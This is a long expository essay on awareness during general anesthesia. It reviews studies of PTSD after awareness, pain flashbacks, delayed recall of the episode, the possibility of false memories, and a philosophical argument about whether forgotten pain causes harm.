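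Janet Osterman, a psychiatrist who studied people with PTSD after awareness, says in HospiMedica's *patient distress caused by ineffective anesthesia* that their memories similarly came back as vivid images, sensations, isolated thoughts and intense emotions. These memories had also stayed vivid, while those of patients who had uneventful operations had faded. But the patients with uneventful operations had nothing comparable to remember, so some of the difference may come from the events themselves rather than a special way of storing trauma. People also go over a terrifying experience far more often than a routine one, which would help to keep it vivid.

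Pandit and colleagues classify traumatic memory as a type of explicit memory. This fits what the patient can recount, but flashbacks are involuntary, and a patient may panic at a reminder before thinking of the operation. One episode can therefore leave both an explicit memory and a learned fear.

### Pain flashbacks

*Pain Flashbacks in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Salomons, Osterman and colleagues, 2004) describes two American patients who woke during surgery and felt the pain of the operation again years later.

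R.V., a retired woman of 68, had undergone a laminectomy (an operation that removes part of a vertebra) 13 years earlier. She remembered waking several times with a burning pain in her back and down her left leg. She could not move, and she heard the surgical team discussing a nerve. She told nobody, neither the hospital staff nor her family. Every night since then, as she drifted into a light sleep with the help of a sleeping pill, the same burning pain had woken her and made her get up and walk around the room. By day she had a different pain, dull and limited to her back. For many years she could not eat with metal cutlery, because she vividly remembered the surgical instruments clinking.

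P.K., a 43-year-old hospital worker, woke while surgeons were closing off her fallopian tubes. Several weeks later, she was in an elevator with a nurse wearing blue scrubs and a mask. She felt trapped and unreal, and then had severe pain behind her breastbone, where the breathing tube had hurt her. The pain stopped when she left the elevator. After that, blue scrubs brought it on every time, even on television, and eventually the color blue alone was enough. Doctors found nothing wrong with her heart.

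Both women had PTSD, with scores of 81 and 75 on a scale where the maximum is 136 and 45 is enough for a diagnosis. Both improved with trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy. R.V.'s night pain went away while her daytime pain stayed the same, which suggests the two had different causes. P.K. still had some chest pain when she saw scrubs, but it was milder.

Salomons and colleagues think fear conditioning was involved. The scrubs, or for R.V. the feeling of drifting off, had accompanied the pain and later triggered the fear. The spread of the fear from scrubs to anything blue also fits this explanation, because conditioned fear often extends to things that resemble the original cue.

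It is harder to explain how fear could produce pain in one particular place. Fear releases adrenaline-like chemicals that make people more sensitive to pain, and the amygdala can affect pain signals in the spinal cord, but both effects act on the whole body. Salomons and colleagues therefore suggest that fear may amplify a faint signal from tissue damaged in the operation, which the patient would not otherwise notice. The fear would make the sensation more unpleasant, and fragments of the memory would lead the patient to recognize it as the pain of the surgery. This explanation fits R.V., who had a damaged back, fairly well, but it fits P.K. less well because there is little reason to think that a breathing tube caused an injury that lasted three years.

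Another possibility is that the brain stores something of the pain itself. Salomons and colleagues cite experiments in which electrical stimulation of the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, caused chest pain only in patients who had felt that pain before.

Both cases call for caution. The patients were comparing a present pain with one they had felt years earlier. Their medical records showed no sign of awareness, but awareness often goes unrecorded, and P.K.'s description of her operation matched the surgeon's report. Panic attacks can also cause chest pain, but Salomons and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely for P.K. because her pain was confined to a small area that matched the position of the tube. They also admit that conditioning does not explain why the clinking of cutlery upset R.V. without causing her pain.

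These women's symptoms resemble those of the animals that learned fear under anesthetics. But both women were conscious during the episodes they described, so their cases don't show that an unconscious patient can learn fear.

### Following patients for years

Published estimates of how many aware patients develop PTSD range from none to 71%. The researchers found their patients in very different ways.

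Osterman, Hopper and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness under anesthesia and the development of posttraumatic stress disorder*, studied people who reported being awake during a past operation. Laukkala, Ranta and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Outcomes after Intraoperative Awareness with Recall*, traced patients whose awareness had been documented when it happened.

Other teams looked for cases of awareness among surgical patients in general. Sandin and colleagues in Sweden interviewed about 12,000 patients after surgery and found 18 who had been aware, along with one who had been paralyzed by mistake while awake. Lennmarken and colleagues tried to trace these patients about two years later. Samuelsson and colleagues asked 2,681 patients about to have an operation whether they had ever woken during an earlier one. Of the 98 who thought so, the researchers accepted 46 as genuine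 cases.

Three teams drew on larger projects. Leslie, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Posttraumatic stress disorder in aware patients from the B-aware trial*, followed up high-risk patients from a trial of BIS monitoring. Whitlock, Rodebaugh and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological sequelae of surgery in a prospective cohort of patients*, followed up patients from three later prevention trials in the United States and Canada. Odor, Bampoe and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of accidental awareness during general anaesthesia in obstetrics*, questioned 3,115 obstetric patients at 72 English hospitals three times over 30 days.

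| Study | Source of patients | Aware patients studied | Time since surgery | Result in aware patients | Result in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osterman and colleagues | People reporting past awareness | 16 | Mean 17.9 years | PTSD in 9 (56%) | PTSD in 0 of 10 |
| Lennmarken and colleagues (2002) | Interviews after surgery | 9 | About 2 years | 4 severely disabled (44%) | None |
| Samuelsson and colleagues (2007) | Patients awaiting a new operation | 46 | Varied | Late symptoms in 15 (33%), PTSD in 1 (2%) | None |
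| Leslie and colleagues | B-Aware trial | 7 | Several years | PTSD in 5 (71%) | PTSD in 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Laukkala and colleagues | Documented cases | 9 | Median 17.2 years | PTSD in none | No apparent difference in 9 controls |
| Whitlock and colleagues | Three prevention trials | 35 | Median 2 years | Above screening cutoff: 15 (43%); fuller picture of PTSD: 5 (14%) | 29 of 184 (16%); 14 of 184 (7.6%) |
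| Odor and colleagues | Interviews after obstetric surgery | 12 | 30 days | Provisional PTSD in 4 (33%) | Lower symptom scores |

### Why the results differ so much

Recruitment explains the contrast between Osterman's result and Laukkala's better than time since surgery, which was about 17 or 18 years in both studies. Someone who still has nightmares about an operation has a reason to volunteer for a study of awareness, while someone who wasn't much troubled by it may not think their experience is worth reporting. Osterman's 56% is therefore the rate of PTSD among people who came forward, and is a poor estimate of how often awareness leads to PTSD.

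Sandin's *Awareness 1960 – 2001* compares late symptoms across studies that recruited patients in different ways. The rate was 84% among patients who made legal claims, 69% among those referred by colleagues, and 49% where researchers used both referrals and advertisements. It was 21% in the Swedish patients whom Sandin's own team found by interviewing everyone. Pain during the operation was about as common in the Swedish patients (37%) as in the referred ones (39%), but mental distress was only half as common (47% against 92%). The referred patients, who fared worse afterwards, may therefore also have had worse episodes.

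The Swedish figure is limited too, because it covers only the first three weeks. Four of the 19 patients had symptoms in that period, and all four said they had recovered. Two years later, Lennmarken and colleagues found four severely disabled patients among the nine they reached. Even if everyone they missed was well, about a fifth of the original group was severely disabled, so the early interviews greatly understated the lasting harm.

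Losing patients to follow-up can make PTSD look rarer or more common than it is. Sandin points out that avoidance is a symptom of PTSD, so patients harmed by awareness may avoid doctors and refuse to discuss it. Patients who have recovered may also see no point in taking part. Leslie and colleagues tried to follow 13 patients who had been aware, but some had died, and they have results for only seven. If none of the other six had PTSD, the rate would fall from 71% to 38%. Whitlock and colleagues have questionnaire scores for 35 of their 68 aware patients. Depending on how the other 33 would have scored, the share of the 68 above the cutoff could be anywhere from 22% to 71%.

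Several of the groups were also very small. Five cases among seven patients is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%, and none among nine is consistent with a rate as high as 34%. If 15% of all aware patients had PTSD, a study of nine would find no cases almost a quarter of the time. Laukkala's result is therefore good evidence against a rate like Osterman's 56% in ordinary aware patients, but it doesn't show that awareness is harmless. Medical News Today also reports that none of these nine episodes met the definition of a potentially traumatic event. A PTSD diagnosis requires such an event, so none of the nine patients could have been diagnosed on the basis of their awareness, whatever their symptoms.

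### Screening scores and the comparison group

The two pairs of percentages from Whitlock and colleagues measure different things. Patients filled in a checklist of PTSD symptoms related to their surgery, and a total above a cutoff meant they might have the disorder. But poor sleep, irritability and trouble concentrating can produce a high total, and these can follow a serious operation for other reasons. Whitlock and colleagues therefore also counted how many patients above the cutoff had the range of symptoms that a diagnosis requires. Only five of the 15 aware patients above the cutoff did.

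The comparison group is the most useful part of the study. For each patient with definite or possible awareness, the researchers chose about six who denied any awareness but were similar in age, sex, type of surgery and risk of awareness. Of the comparison patients who completed the checklist, 16% scored above the cutoff and 7.6% had the fuller set of PTSD symptoms. Surgery is frightening and painful even when the anesthetic works, so some aware patients would have developed PTSD anyway.

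Awareness was clearly associated with more symptoms, but it is less certain from these data that it increased PTSD itself. The PTSD rate was nearly double (14% against 7.6%), but with only five cases among the aware patients, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five. Including cases of possible awareness may also have weakened the comparison, since some of those patients may not have been awake.

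The obstetric study also had a comparison group. Thirty days after surgery, the aware patients had a median score of 15 on a scale of psychological impact, compared with 3 for the others. The highest score, 64, came from a patient who had not been aware.

### A rough estimate

In the table's studies, 15 of 109 aware patients (14%) had PTSD or something close to it. This count leaves out Osterman's volunteers and Lennmarken's patients, for whom the outcome was disability and not a diagnosis. The total is crude because it mixes diagnoses made after a month with others made after 17 years. The 14% is close to two other estimates that Pandit and colleagues cite, about 15% from Leslie's team and 13% from the anesthesiologist George Mashour. In Leslie's and Whitlock's comparison groups combined, 8% of patients had PTSD.

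*Post-Anesthesia Awareness and PTSD Risk*, a systematic review of eight studies from 2000 to 2025, reports PTSD rates from 0% to 56%. Leslie's 71% falls outside that range, so the review must have left it out. An earlier review by Aceto and colleagues in 2013 found a range of 0% to 70%, so twelve more years of research have done little to narrow the estimate.

Newer cohorts of ordinary surgical patients add little evidence about post-traumatic stress, because awareness is so rare. *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* (Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa, 2024) followed 300 patients in Oman for a month and found awareness in one of them (0.3%).

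Emergency departments may provide better numbers. Doctors there often paralyze patients to put them on a ventilator and then give too little sedation or give it late. In *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder*, Fuller, Driver and colleagues (2023) cite three studies in which 3.3% to 7.4% of surviving patients remembered being awake while paralyzed. Their own trial, ED-AWARENESS-2, was designed to enroll 3,090 patients and measure PTSD symptoms after 30 and 180 days. It tests whether doctors can prevent awareness by using succinylcholine, which paralyzes for about five minutes, instead of rocuronium, which can last up to 150 minutes. At the earlier rates, the trial would include 100 to 230 aware patients, compared with 134 in all seven studies in the table. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah lists the last follow-up for September 2027. The researchers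 will still have to separate the effects of awareness from those of critical illness, since 25–35% of people who survive a critical illness develop PTSD.

### Distress at the time and harm afterwards

The audit's strongest finding is about distress during the episode. Pandit and colleagues had enough information on 138 patients to compare that distress with their later harm.

| | Moderate or severe lasting harm | Little or no lasting harm | Total |
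|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed at the time | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Not distressed at the time | 2 | 66 | 68 |

The odds of lasting harm were 55 to 15 (3.67) among distressed patients and 2 to 66 (0.030) among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 121.

Distressed patients were about 27 times as likely as the others to suffer lasting harm, with a risk of 79% compared with 3%. The odds ratio of 121 is much higher because odds ratios exceed ratios of risk by a wide margin when an outcome is common in one of the groups. It is also imprecise, because only two undistressed patients came to harm. A third would have lowered it to 79, and the usual calculation of uncertainty gives a range from about 27 to 550. Even the low end of that range is a very strong association.

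However, the panel usually judged lasting harm from the patient's condition when the report was made. 52% of reports came within a week of the operation, so the ratings for those patients were mostly predictions. Pandit and colleagues warn that some early reports may have missed harm that developed later, and that others may have recorded distress that soon passed. A rating of moderate harm also required much less than PTSD. It could mean moderate anxiety about future anesthetics, with some effect on daily life, in a patient who would probably benefit from professional help.

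A second problem is that a quarter of the patients first reported their awareness after a year or more. By then, someone who has had nightmares for years may remember the episode as more frightening than it was, and someone who is no longer troubled by it may understate how frightening it was. The panel also learned about the distress during the episode and the harm afterward from the same report, so the two were bound to agree more closely than if researchers had measured them separately.

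The association is probably real despite these problems, even if the number is unreliable. Samuelsson and colleagues, who recruited their patients in a completely different way, also found that patients who reacted with strong emotion during the episode were more likely to have symptoms later.

### Paralysis and pain

Paralysis upset more of the audit's patients than pain did. Of those who were distressed, 67% gave being unable to move as the main reason, and only 11% named pain but not paralysis. Distress was most common among patients who had felt both, affecting 17 of 22. *Awareness during anesthesia* (Ghoneim, Block and colleagues, 2009), a review of published cases, also linked being unable to move, feeling helpless and hearing voices to lasting complaints such as poor sleep and fear of future anesthetics.

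Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, argues that this is because patients know what pain is, but being completely unable to move is new to them, and some feel entombed. He also states that in the audit, awareness during general anesthesia caused psychological trauma only in patients who had received a muscle relaxant.

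That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the audit included few patients who were aware but not paralyzed. Awareness was about 17 times rarer without a relaxant (1 in 136,000 anesthetics, compared with 1 in 8,000). Patients who can move are also likely to alert the staff quickly, which may prevent the worst episodes. The relaxant could therefore cause harm by hiding and prolonging awareness, as well as through the fear that paralysis causes.

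Awareness can harm patients even when they feel no pain or paralysis. The panel judged that 25% of those who reported only sounds or touch had moderate or severe lasting effects, compared with 51% of those who reported pain or paralysis.

### Duration and understanding

Longer episodes were not clearly more distressing. Patients who were distressed estimated that their awareness had lasted a median of three minutes, compared with one minute for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.405) because the estimates varied widely within each group, ranging from three seconds to three hours among patients who were not distressed. Patients were judging time under the influence of anesthetics and often while terrified, so the estimates are a poor test of whether duration matters. They do show that an episode that seems to last only a few minutes can cause distress.

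The patient's beliefs about what is happening seem to matter more. One patient in the audit was awake and in pain but not much worried by the paralysis, because they knew it was a normal part of the operation, and they were not afraid of having another anesthetic. In another case, a doctor mistakenly gave the muscle relaxant before the patient was asleep, and the patient thought they were dying of a stroke. The anesthesiologist realized at once and said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it." The patient had flashbacks for two or three days and few problems after that.

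Studies of awake volunteers, cited by Pandit and colleagues, support this. People who expected to be paralyzed, and understood why, did not necessarily find it distressing, although feeling unable to breathe usually did distress them. Pandit and colleagues conclude that an anesthesiologist who suspects awareness should talk reassuringly to the patient, and that this probably matters more than giving a drug to erase the memory. The rat experiments also support this advice, since deepening the anesthetic after a shock did little to reduce the fear.

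However, understanding the situation does not reliably protect people from distress. Of Samuelsson's 46 patients, 37 felt they had understood what was happening and 30 had an acute emotional reaction such as helplessness, fear or panic, so at least 21 had both. Knowing that you have woken up during surgery may help only if you also know that the paralysis will wear off or that someone has noticed.

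The evidence is mixed on whether the staff's response afterwards affects the harm. Some of the audit's patients were more upset by a dismissive reaction than by the episode itself. Nurses told one young patient that it had been a bad dream, and the patient felt believed only after speaking to the anesthesiologist. Yet the panel's ratings of the quality of care were unrelated to the outcome. There were few cases of poor care to compare, and staff may have made the most effort with the patients who were suffering most. Later operations with successful anesthesia can also help. According to HospiMedica's *no long term psychologic effects of anesthetic awareness*, many of Samuelsson's patients became less anxious after having them. The headline is overstated, since a third of the patients had symptoms after their awareness and six had them for more than two months.

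### Who is most at risk

Whitlock and colleagues found that PTSD symptoms were more common in patients who had little social support, had suffered PTSD symptoms before, had previously received mental health treatment, or felt that their life was in danger during surgery. Each of these four factors was associated with symptoms independently of the others and of awareness itself.

Another predictor was dissociation, a feeling of being detached from one's body or surroundings, like P.K.'s sense of unreality in the elevator. Osterman and colleagues had also found that patients who dissociated around the time of surgery were more likely to have PTSD years later. Whitlock and colleagues suggest that dissociation may be a step between a bad experience in surgery and PTSD. Both teams asked about dissociation long after the operation, so patients with PTSD may also have been more likely to remember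 or describe their experience that way.

### Recall after sedation or regional anesthesia

Memories of a procedure can also distress patients whose doctors never intended them to be fully unconscious. *Psychological impact of unexpected explicit recall of events occurring during surgery* (Kent, Mashour and colleagues, 2013) compared 50 patients who had received general anesthesia with 27 who had received sedation or regional anesthesia, which numbs part of the body. All of them came from the American registry to which patients report their own awareness.

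Distress was common in both groups, at 94% after general anesthesia and 78% after sedation or regional anesthesia. About 40% of each group had lasting psychological effects. Among the 27, 15% said a doctor had diagnosed them with PTSD, and the same share said the experience had affected their work.

Everyone in the registry had chosen to report a bad experience, so these percentages don't apply to sedated patients in general. Millions of people remember parts of a procedure under sedation and are not troubled by it. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, because both reported their experiences in the same way. It suggests that the kind of anesthetic makes little difference to how long the effects last among people upset enough to report their memories.

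It also makes it unlikely that lasting harm requires paralysis, since doctors do not normally give muscle relaxants with sedation or regional anesthesia. The patients' expectations may partly explain the harm. Their anesthesiologists regarded some recall as normal, but the patients had expected to remember nothing and may have concluded that something had gone badly wrong. If so, telling patients beforehand that they might hear voices or feel pressure could prevent some of the distress.

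## Memories of awareness that surface late

Some patients who are awake during surgery don't remember it when they come round, but have delayed recall, which is explicit memory of an event that first appears days, weeks or months afterwards. Such a patient can truthfully report on the day of the operation that she remembers nothing, then remember two weeks later that she was awake.

Delayed recall is easy to confuse with delayed reporting. R.V. woke during her back operation and remembered it all along, but told neither the hospital nor her family. Symptoms can also start late in someone who remembered the event from the start. Pandit and colleagues describe patients who became anxious only when they needed another anesthetic, and PTSD from any cause sometimes begins more than six months after the event, occasionally on its anniversary. Implicit memory involves no recollection. A patient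 who panics in a hospital corridor without knowing why may have an implicit memory of her surgery. If she later remembers the incision, she has delayed recall as well.

Doctors often can't tell these apart, because all they learn is the date on which the patient spoke up.

### Asking the same patients three times

The best evidence comes from Sweden. In *Awareness during anaesthesia* (2000), Sandin, Enlund and colleagues report on 11,785 patients whom they set out to interview three times: before the patient left the recovery room, 1–3 days after surgery, and 7–14 days after surgery. They found 18 patients who had been aware. Pandit and colleagues give the number of new cases at each interview:

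| Interview | New cases | Running total | Share of the 18 still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery room | 6 | 6 | 67% |
| 1–3 days | 7 | 13 | 28% |
| 7–14 days | 5 | 18 | – |

A single interview in the recovery room would have missed 12 of the 18 cases and put the rate of awareness at about 1 in 2,000 patients instead of 1 in 650. With so few cases, the true share that such an interview misses could be from about 41% to 87%. Nobody knows how many more memories would have surfaced after two weeks.

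Sandin and colleagues write, more cautiously, that an interview in the recovery room would have detected no more than 11 cases, which means it would have missed at least seven (39%). The figure of 11 may allow for patients who missed the first interview or were too drowsy to answer it. In a later summary, Sandin wrote that memory was delayed by several days in half the cases. All these figures describe the same 18 people, so the safest reading is that one early interview misses between a third and two-thirds of the patients who will eventually remember.

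One late interview would have done much better, since 17 of the 18 cases were apparent at the last one.

Similarly, the American study by Sebel and colleagues found 14 of its 25 cases only at the later interview. Some of those 14 patients may have missed the earlier one, because interviewers reached 85% of patients in the recovery room and 67% afterwards. But the share of patients who said they remembered something between going to sleep and waking up also rose, from 0.30% in the recovery room to 0.61% at the later interview. Reports of dreaming fell from 6% to 3.4%, though they should have risen as well if patients had simply become readier to say yes.

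Even so, a patient who first reports a memory in a later interview may have had it earlier and kept quiet. Most of the 46 aware patients in Samuelsson's study had told someone about their awareness, but only half had told hospital staff, and a third of those who told staff or family met with skepticism. A patient in a recovery room depends on the people she would be complaining about, so she might well say nothing yet.

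### Reports that arrive years later

Other sources contain much longer delays, but they are weaker evidence of delayed recall. In the 2009 review by Ghoneim, Block and colleagues, which covered 271 published reports of awareness, 49% of the cases were identified on the day of surgery and 37% only after more than a week. A patient who remembered everything on waking but first told her surgeon at a checkup ten days later would count among the 37%.

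The National Audit Project has the same limitation. Patients made 34% of its 141 accepted reports on the day of the operation and 25% after a year or more. The longest delay among everyone who contacted the audit was 62 years, according to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP5*. Pandit reports in a separate chapter that the median delay was about 31 years for the cases with no medical notes to check.

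Patients rarely explained why they had waited. One delayed reporting the episode out of fear of ridicule and reluctance to relive it. Many others may have lacked an occasion to mention it, since the person they first told was most often (in 43% of cases) a different anesthesiologist, usually one assessing them for another operation. A person who woke during surgery in her twenties and next needed an anesthetic in her fifties could easily report the episode 30 years late without ever having forgotten it.

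Comparisons between ways of finding cases have a related problem. *Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall* (Mashour, Kent and colleagues, 2013) compared two methods of detecting awareness in the same 18,847 patients. A structured interview about a month after surgery found 19 cases (0.1%), while routine quality checks on the day after surgery found about three (0.02%). The interview came later, but it also used a better question. In the routine check, patients were asked only whether they had had any problems with the anesthetic, so someone who had woken briefly and not minded could honestly have said no.

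Late recall can't fully explain the low numbers in hospital records either. Deis and colleagues expected about 65 cases in their 647,009 records, even on a conservative estimate of 1 in 10,000, and found seven. Staff usually closed records soon after the patient left the recovery room. If two-thirds of memories surface after that point, the records should still have contained about 22 cases. Staff must have overlooked most of the other 15 or so, or not bothered to flag them.

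### Anne-Marie Aaen

The most detailed account of delayed recall is *Through and beyond anaesthesia awareness* (2010), by Aaen, a Danish psychologist, and Møller, one of the doctors who anesthetized her. It describes her emergency cesarean in January 2004, when she was less than 26 weeks pregnant and the umbilical cord had slipped down and cut off her baby's blood supply.

The anesthetic only partly worked. Aaen was awake, but drugged enough to forget that she was having a baby. She felt her muscles twitch and then stop working, a metal blade pushed into her mouth, an arm thrust into her vagina, cold liquid on her belly and then the incision. Not knowing why this was happening, she concluded that she was being raped, strangled and cut up. She blacked out from terror for a few seconds at a time. Minutes later, after her son was delivered, she received a large dose of opioids and drifted off.

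When she woke up, she remembered none of it and behaved calmly and rationally. Over the next few days she cried a lot and was terribly frightened without understanding why. She and her husband thought she was afraid for their son, who weighed 751 grams and was seriously ill. But the fear continued after he had recovered and come home.

The memories returned over the first few months as nightmares and flashbacks. She would wake at night terrified of choking, with an image of something sharp and shiny being forced down her throat. At first she refused to connect this with the anesthetic, because it seemed too brutal to be true. After more than six months she told her husband and then her family doctor, and they suggested the connection.

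About ten months after the birth, she met Kirsten Møller, who had been a trainee anesthesiologist at the time. Møller readily believed her. The anesthesia machine had failed its self-test, so the team had relied on injected drugs. Møller had first put the breathing tube into the esophagus and had to reinsert it, and the propofol line had come out of place. The arm that Aaen took for a rapist's belonged to someone holding the baby back from the pelvis.

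Her fear began before she could recall its cause, as one would expect if the operation had first left an implicit memory. But her son's illness would also explain her early fear, and a mother who had expected her baby to die for months might stay frightened for some time. Her memories came back in the first few months, but she told nobody until after six months, so the delay in recall overlapped with the delay in reporting.

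Aaen was almost certainly awake, given how much went wrong with the anesthetic. The exact content of her memory is less certain. She wrote her account six years later, after regular meetings in which Møller explained the procedure and taught her to put a breathing tube into a dummy, so some of the detail could have come from him. A written record of the nightmares from before she met Møller would have settled this.

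### Why a memory might take days to appear

Pandit and colleagues favor interference as the explanation. A patient who wakes during surgery wakes at least once more afterwards. The later awakening makes more sense to her, so she remembers it better, and that memory interferes with her recall of the first. As it fades, the memory of the operation becomes easier to recall. Experiments on ordinary memory have found this kind of recovery. The explanation also fits the Swedish timetable, because memories of the recovery room are freshest when the first interview takes place. However, no one seems to have checked whether patients with a clear memory of the recovery room take longer to recall being awake in surgery.

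Being asked repeatedly may also help. *A case study of witness consistency and memory recovery* (2016) describes an experiment by Bluck and colleagues, who asked people three times in an hour about the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict, eight months earlier. The participants recalled new information each time without making more errors. Odinot, Memon and colleagues likewise found in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* (2013) that a second interview drew new details from witnesses with little loss of accuracy. But these people already remembered the event and were adding details, whereas a patient with delayed recall at first remembers nothing. Repetition also doesn't seem essential, since Mashour found awareness at nearly the same rate with a single interview after a month (0.10%) as Sebel did with two interviews (0.13%). The hospitals and patients differed, so this is only a hint. Randomly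 assigning patients to a first interview either in the recovery room or two weeks later would separate the effect of time from that of repetition.

Another possibility is that the patient has the memory but doesn't know where it belongs. Source memory, which is memory of where, when or how one learned something, often fails, as when someone remembers a joke but not who told it. The patient is unconscious before and after an episode of awareness, so she has little to connect it to. The standard interview asks whether she remembers anything between going to sleep and waking up. She might remember voices, assume that she heard them in the recovery room, and say no. Sebel and colleagues would have made the same assumption, because they did not count memories of music or conversation that probably came from just before or after the operation.

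One patient in the audit reported a dream of being paralyzed and unable to communicate for a few minutes, comfortably and without pain. Nobody had switched on the vaporizer, which supplies the inhaled anesthetic, for about that long. Pandit and colleagues doubt that many patients mistake awareness for dreaming, since most dreams around surgery are pleasant and unrelated to the depth of anesthesia. Patients can also misinterpret memories of awareness in other ways. HospiMedica reports that eight of Samuelsson's patients understood only later that they had been aware during surgery, though they may have had the memory from the start.

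A simpler explanation for why patients reported nothing at the first interview is that they still had some anesthetic in their bodies. Sedated volunteers who could converse but later recalled nothing show that small doses impair the storage of new memories. It's less clear that small doses impair retrieval of a memory formed an hour earlier, though a drowsy person probably doesn't search very hard. The drugs could explain the delay in the seven patients who first remembered at 1–3 days. They are a poor explanation for the five who still reported nothing then, when their heads should have been clear, and remembered a week or more after surgery. For those five, interference or a failure of source memory is more likely.

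Memories can also become more detailed over time. On waking, an elderly patient in the audit reported having heard voices and felt some pain. By the next day, the patient described the agony of a knife cutting into skin and of flesh being pulled apart. The patient may have been retrieving more of the memory as the drugs wore off, or may have been adding to it.

### Repression

According to a well-known and much disputed theory, people can repress a very traumatic memory, such as one of childhood sexual abuse, and uncover it years later. Aaen's case looks like an example, since her experience was horrifying and came back in nightmares.

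Pandit and colleagues object that delayed memories of surgery are often neutral. A patient has no need to protect herself from the memory of a surgeon asking for a clamp, so something other than repression must be able to delay recall. Repression could still have played a part in a case as terrible as Aaen's, but it isn't needed to explain her delayed recall. She was drugged, did not understand what was happening, and received a large dose of opioids straight afterwards.

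In the audit, the delay before a report had no clear relation to how distressed the patient had been, whereas one might expect the most frightened patients to report last if terror hid memories. The most distressed group were patients who had been paralyzed by mistake before receiving any anesthetic. Most of them told the anesthesiologist who had treated them, which suggests that they remembered it early. This evidence is indirect, because the audit recorded when and to whom people spoke, not when they first remembered.

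### Could the late memories be false?

People reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and false information can get built in. In an experiment that Pandit and colleagues describe, Loftus and Palmer showed people a film of a car crash and then asked them to estimate the cars' speed. When the question used the verb "smashed" instead of "hit", people gave higher estimates and remembered broken glass that was not in the film. Other researchers have led people to remember whole events that never happened. Adults who saw doctored photographs of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon came to remember the ride. Magnusson (2020) interviewed preschoolers about something that had never happened to them; 31.1% at first agreed that they remembered it, and 15.6% went on to give an account with more than 40 details. Otgaar, Howe and Bucken note that false memories feel as authentic as true ones,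 so a person's sincerity does not help to detect them.

In all these experiments, someone supplied the false information. Pandit and colleagues argue that spontaneous reports of awareness are therefore unlikely to be false, because nobody describes to patients how anesthesia and surgery feel in the detail they would need to build a convincing memory. The argument is strong for a patient who repeats what the surgeons said about where to cut. It is weaker for reports of voices, pain and being unable to move, which anyone could imagine after seeing a film about awareness during surgery. It is weaker still for someone describing an operation from 30 years ago, who has had decades to read and talk about the subject.

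Medical notes help, but usually only by showing that the patient could have been awake. For example, a note that the vaporizer was empty does not confirm a particular memory of pain.

Interviewers in the Swedish and American studies questioned patients more than once rather than waiting for them to come forward. Pandit and colleagues say it is unknown whether repeated questioning ever creates false memories. The questions are fairly neutral and do not mention pain, paralysis or voices, so they are far less suggestive than a doctored photograph or the hypnosis that Levinson used. But asking patients for the third time whether they remember anything might imply that they should.

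Twelve of the 11,785 Swedish patients, or about one in 980, first reported awareness at a later interview. Awareness is so rare that repeated questioning could account for all twelve reports if it gave a false memory to just one patient in a thousand. Sebel and colleagues also note that the Swedish total includes several cases that the researchers could not confirm. I doubt that most of the late memories are false, because a neutral question seems unlikely to create a false memory, but the interview studies can't rule this out. Researchers could test it by making audio recordings of operations and checking whether remarks that patients recall after two weeks match the recordings as well as remarks recalled on the first day.

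### One answer of "nothing"

In the Swedish study, a patient had about a 1 in 650 chance of reporting awareness within two weeks. If she said in the recovery room that she remembered nothing, the chance was only a third lower, about 1 in 980. The risk after such an answer is low mostly because awareness is rare.

A "no" is much less reassuring when there is already a reason for suspicion. Suppose the vaporizer was empty for ten minutes and the patient's doctor thinks it equally likely that she will or won't come to remember being awake. If the first interview misses two-thirds of the patients who eventually remember, her "no" should lower the probability from 50% to only 40%. If it misses 39%, Sandin and colleagues' more favorable figure, the probability falls to 28%. Asking about symptoms as well as memory might help. When a patient has reported awareness, Pandit and colleagues recommend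 checking for flashbacks, nightmares, new anxiety and depression within 24 hours and again at two weeks. The same checks on patients who report nothing might have detected Aaen's fear before she could explain it, although most doctors would have accepted her family's explanation.

A second "no" at 1–3 days lowers an ordinary patient's risk of later recall to about 1 in 2,400. A third at two weeks makes later recall unlikely, though Aaen's memories took months to surface. These are only the odds that a patient will ever remember being aware. Patients who follow commands under general anesthesia and then forget them would answer "nothing" at every interview.

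## Whether distress that is never recalled can do lasting harm

Suppose a patient wakes for two minutes during surgery, feels the surgeon cutting, and never remembers it. People who ask whether this harmed her might mean that it was bad for her while it lasted, or that it made her life worse afterwards, perhaps by leaving her afraid of hospitals. If those two minutes were terrible, they were bad for her even if they changed nothing later. A patient might also develop a lasting fear from something that didn't bother her at the time.

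*ConsCIOUS-3* (Sanders, Carayannis et al., 2021) cites a survey in which 60% of participants found it unacceptable to be aware of events during surgery even if they could not recall them afterwards. A survey of attitudes cannot establish whether such awareness causes later harm.

### Glannon on amnesia and harm

In 2014, the philosopher Walter Glannon discussed patients who wake during surgery and later forget it. He holds that an event harms a person if it defeats their interests and makes them worse off. Everyone has an interest in avoiding pain, so pain during surgery harms a patient even if they forget it. But he argues that amnesia limits the harm to the time when the patient felt the pain, and that it can also reduce the suffering during that time.

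The second point depends on a distinction between pain and suffering, which is the emotional response to pain. Partly separate brain networks handle the two, so a drugged patient might feel pain without minding it much. Suffering also comes from dreading more pain, which a patient can do only if she remembers the pain she has just had. A drug that stops her forming that memory would therefore spare her the dread.

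Glannon concludes that an anesthesiologist who discovers that a patient is awake may give a drug to block the memory without the patient's consent. But he doesn't think forgetting makes pain acceptable. He thinks it would be wrong to tell someone facing major surgery that any pain won't be bad for her because she won't remember it.

The argument about dread rests on a confusion between memory over seconds and memory over hours. A patient needs to remember the last cut only briefly to fear the next one. The sedated volunteers whom Pandit and colleagues describe could remember words briefly, so they could presumably have dreaded something too. A patient may therefore have dreaded the next cut during her operation even if she has forgotten the operation by the evening.

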